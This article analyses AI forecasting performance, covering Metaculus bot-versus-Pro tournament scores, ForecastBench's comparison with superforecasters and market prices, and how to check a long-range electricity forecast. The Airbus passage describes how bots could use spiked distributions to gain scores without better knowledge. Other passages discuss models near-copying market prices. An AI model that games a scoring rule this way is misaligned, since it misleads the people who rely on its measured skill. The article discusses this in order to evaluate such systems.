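The bots scored −23.2 on 21 numerical questions in the second quarter of 2025 and +3.47 on another 21 in spring 2026. Numerical questions were the only type on which they came out ahead in the spring tournament, where they scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions.

That lead is tiny. It adds up to 73 points over 21 questions, and a team earns 69 points on a single question by giving the true value twice the probability its opponent does. One more surprising outcome could have reversed the result. Metaculus gave no margin of error because the sample was too small and the scores too irregular for its usual method.

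The improvement since 2025 is much better supported. The total went from about −487 points to +73, a swing too large for one lucky question to explain easily, and the bots improved on the other question types too. Bots appear to have roughly caught up with the Pros on short-range numerical questions, but there is no good evidence that they have overtaken them. The summer score of −0.26 covers all question types together, so it doesn't show whether the bots kept their lead on numerical questions.

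Two features of the tournament also affect these scores.

**Rejected forecasts.** Every numerical question has a lower and an upper bound, and Metaculus's software rejects a forecast that puts almost none of its probability between them. If a bot confuses thousands with millions, its forecast will probably fall far outside the bounds. Metaculus then leaves the bot out of the team's average for that question instead of penalising it. The Pros can't enter such forecasts either, so the comparison is fair, but the scores make bots look safer than they are. The planner's own system might well make the same mistake and forecast 14,000 TWh. She could copy the safeguard by setting bounds before she asks for a forecast, but she should count each rejection as an error when she judges the system.

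Smaller unit errors do get through. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of its own analyses and other research, reports that a leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit bug. Several successful developers also complained that Metaculus's template for newcomers handles numbers poorly.

Bots could raise their scores with spiked distributions on a question about how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus had originally set the question up to allow any value. A bot could therefore move probability from values such as 60.5 to 60 and 61. If the spikes fill a tenth of the space between whole numbers, the curve is ten times as high at each of them, which would add 230 points without any better knowledge of aircraft. The real gain would be smaller because Metaculus limits how sharp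 a curve can be, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The trick was practical only for bots, which submit their curves through software, while people have to draw theirs on a screen.

When Metaculus notices such questions, it fixes them by treating each whole number as a separate outcome. This is presumably why the +3.47 figure leaves out six of the 27 numerical questions that the Pros answered in spring. The averages for the other question types imply that the bots scored about +1 on those six. Converting the questions therefore didn't produce the bots' lead, although an undetected spike could have contributed to it.

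The score also comes from a team of bots, and few users have ten top bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

### Which search to use

The choice of search service seems to matter little. In spring, eleven of Metaculus's bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of finding information. The best search service led the next best by about a quarter of a point per question, far less than the margin of error. Second-place AskNews scored higher than a bot with no search, but even their margins of error overlapped. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes the same pattern in three earlier seasons, when a different service came first each time.

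Searching can still help. The review also cites a live test of another system in which removing search multiplied the error of its probabilities by 3.6. DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and a stronger one may make better use of what it finds. Among 39 developers who answered a survey in autumn 2025, those who used more sources tended to score higher. That may be because more dedicated developers both use more sources and score higher, and none of the links that Metaculus found in its spring survey was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of links it had tested. For a planner with a fixed folder of reports, checking that the right passage reaches the model is probably a better use of time than comparing search services.

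### ForecastBench and the market price

The other large live comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its questions are all yes-or-no. Half are about data series, such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

In July 2026, FRI reported that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and was the first AI system to rank above their median forecast on the market questions. On the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. FRI thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and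 working out how often something usually happens.

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare these with forecasts that systems made on different questions two years later, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams.

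The Metaculus tournaments avoid both problems, because a team of Pros answers the same questions as the bots in the same few days. Good Judgment noted in July that the Pros had led every Metaculus comparison by a large margin. But Metaculus's spring results, published in September as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), showed that the Pros' lead had nearly disappeared, even with a fresh human team.

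A more serious objection is that a model can look like a good forecaster on the market questions by repeating the market's price with small changes, which contributes little. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

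Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this by comparing 527 entries with the market itself. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after he allowed for having run 527 tests. He also worked out what an entrant would score by submitting the price unchanged. These are scores on the Brier Index, the scale that Murphy used:

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index |
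|---|---|
| FRI's simple models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's simple models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

FRI's simple models would have scored higher by copying the market price than by reasoning about it. They had no news or other tools, so their score of 51.5 is weak evidence of what a full forecasting system could do without the price. But it does show that a score of 68 on these questions can come almost entirely from the market price.

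FRI has good replies to this objection. It claimed that AI systems match superforecasters, which can be true whether or not either group beats the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices. Dominus's main test is harder than it sounds, because ForecastBench measures everyone against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price they saw. Both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat even that price when each is tested alone, and other people had singled them out before Dominus ran his analysis. The best system therefore probably adds something to the market's forecast, though this is unproven. The objection is much stronger against the rest of the leaderboard, where 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than they would have by copying the market price.

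A smaller test by the Financial Times points the same way. It compared an AI system with the betting and futures markets on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

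The planner probably has no market price for her country's data centres, so a system that depends on one would lose its main advantage. ForecastBench's data questions are closer to hers than its market questions, but they still have yes-or-no answers. FRI planned to add *quantile questions* in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecasters. Forecasters answer these questions with points on a probability distribution, such as the value that a quantity has a 10% chance of falling below, so the questions would test the forecast ranges she needs.

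### Forecasts for 2030

All the spring questions in FutureEval resolved between January and May 2026, within about four months of the forecasts. Projections in documents often reach much further, like the IEA's for data centres in 2030 and 2035. Skill at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to these longer periods, because recent values are a much better guide to the next quarter than to the next decade. Metaculus reminds its own bots that "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is sensible advice for forecasting next month's gasoline price but may be poor advice for forecasting an industry that could double in size.

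Waiting for the 2030 figures won't settle the matter either. By the time they come out, the model that made the forecast will be several generations old, so a planner in 2031 would know how good that model was but would be using a different one.

Long projections also tend to involve kinds of questions that the tournaments leave out. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed three of these in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), after talking to people at FRI. He thinks AI systems are as good as or better than the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The evidence above more strongly supports "as good as".

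The first kind is the *conditional* forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else does. Projections of electricity use are often conditional. The IEA's figures, for example, depend on how quickly people adopt AI. The planner might ask how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 if the government stops approving new grid connections. Alexander reports that when FRI tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

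The planner may want a *causal* forecast of how much difference the halt itself would make. Governments are most likely to halt connections where demand is already growing fast, so countries with a halt may have higher electricity use than countries without one, even if each halt reduced it. A system could therefore give an accurate conditional forecast and still mislead someone deciding whether to impose a halt. Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody observes the same country both with and without the halt. FRI is experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. This lets them measure the true effect, though success in a game is only indirect evidence about power grids.

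Alexander's third kind is forecasting AI progress, which matters here because data centres' electricity use depends on it. He argues that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Some of the experts he consulted don't think these forecasts pose a special problem. One favourable case is FRI's October 2025 projection, cited in *AI Forecasting in 2026*, that AI would reach parity with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. FRI announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before its central estimate but well within the interval.

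### Checking a long forecast along the way

The planner can get some evidence about a forecast for 2030 much sooner. She can ask for a value and a range for every year up to 2030, each with its own resolution rule, and compare them with the figures as they come out. Here are three forecasts from the two readings she started with. The first uses the misread 2022 figure of 10 TWh and the others use the corrected 12 TWh:

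| Year | Misread figure, constant percentage | Corrected figure, constant percentage | Corrected figure, constant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 19.6 TWh | 16.3 TWh | 16.0 TWh |
| 2027 | 23.2 TWh | 17.6 TWh | 17.0 TWh |
| 2028 | 27.4 TWh | 19.1 TWh | 18.0 TWh |
| 2030 | 38.4 TWh | 22.2 TWh | 20.0 TWh |

If the grid operator reports 16.2 TWh for 2026, that will be strong evidence against the first forecast, four years before its final date. It won't help distinguish the other two, which differ by only 0.3 TWh in 2026, probably less than the error in the operator's estimate. Even in 2028 they differ by only about 1 TWh. Checking intermediate values can therefore reveal a wrong starting point or growth rate early, but may not reveal until late that growth is levelling off or speeding up.

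Other figures can give the planner an earlier warning. If the forecast assumes that companies will build twenty large data centres by 2030, she can also ask how many will have planning permission by the end of 2027 and how many will have a grid connection by the end of 2028. Monthly electricity demand in the areas where data centres cluster is available even sooner. These figures test the forecast's assumptions, so if one differs from what was expected, she can see which assumption to reconsider.

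One building boom could push both 2027 and 2028 above their ranges, so the yearly values are not independent tests. With well-calibrated 90% ranges, the chance that both years fall outside is 1% if misses are unrelated, but 10% if a miss in one year always comes with a miss in the other. Two misses in a row are a reason to revise the forecast, but weaker evidence against the system than two misses on unrelated subjects.

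When she revises the forecast, she should keep the original with its date. If she overwrites it each year, the only forecast for 2030 left in the file will eventually be the one made in 2029, when 2030 was much easier to predict.
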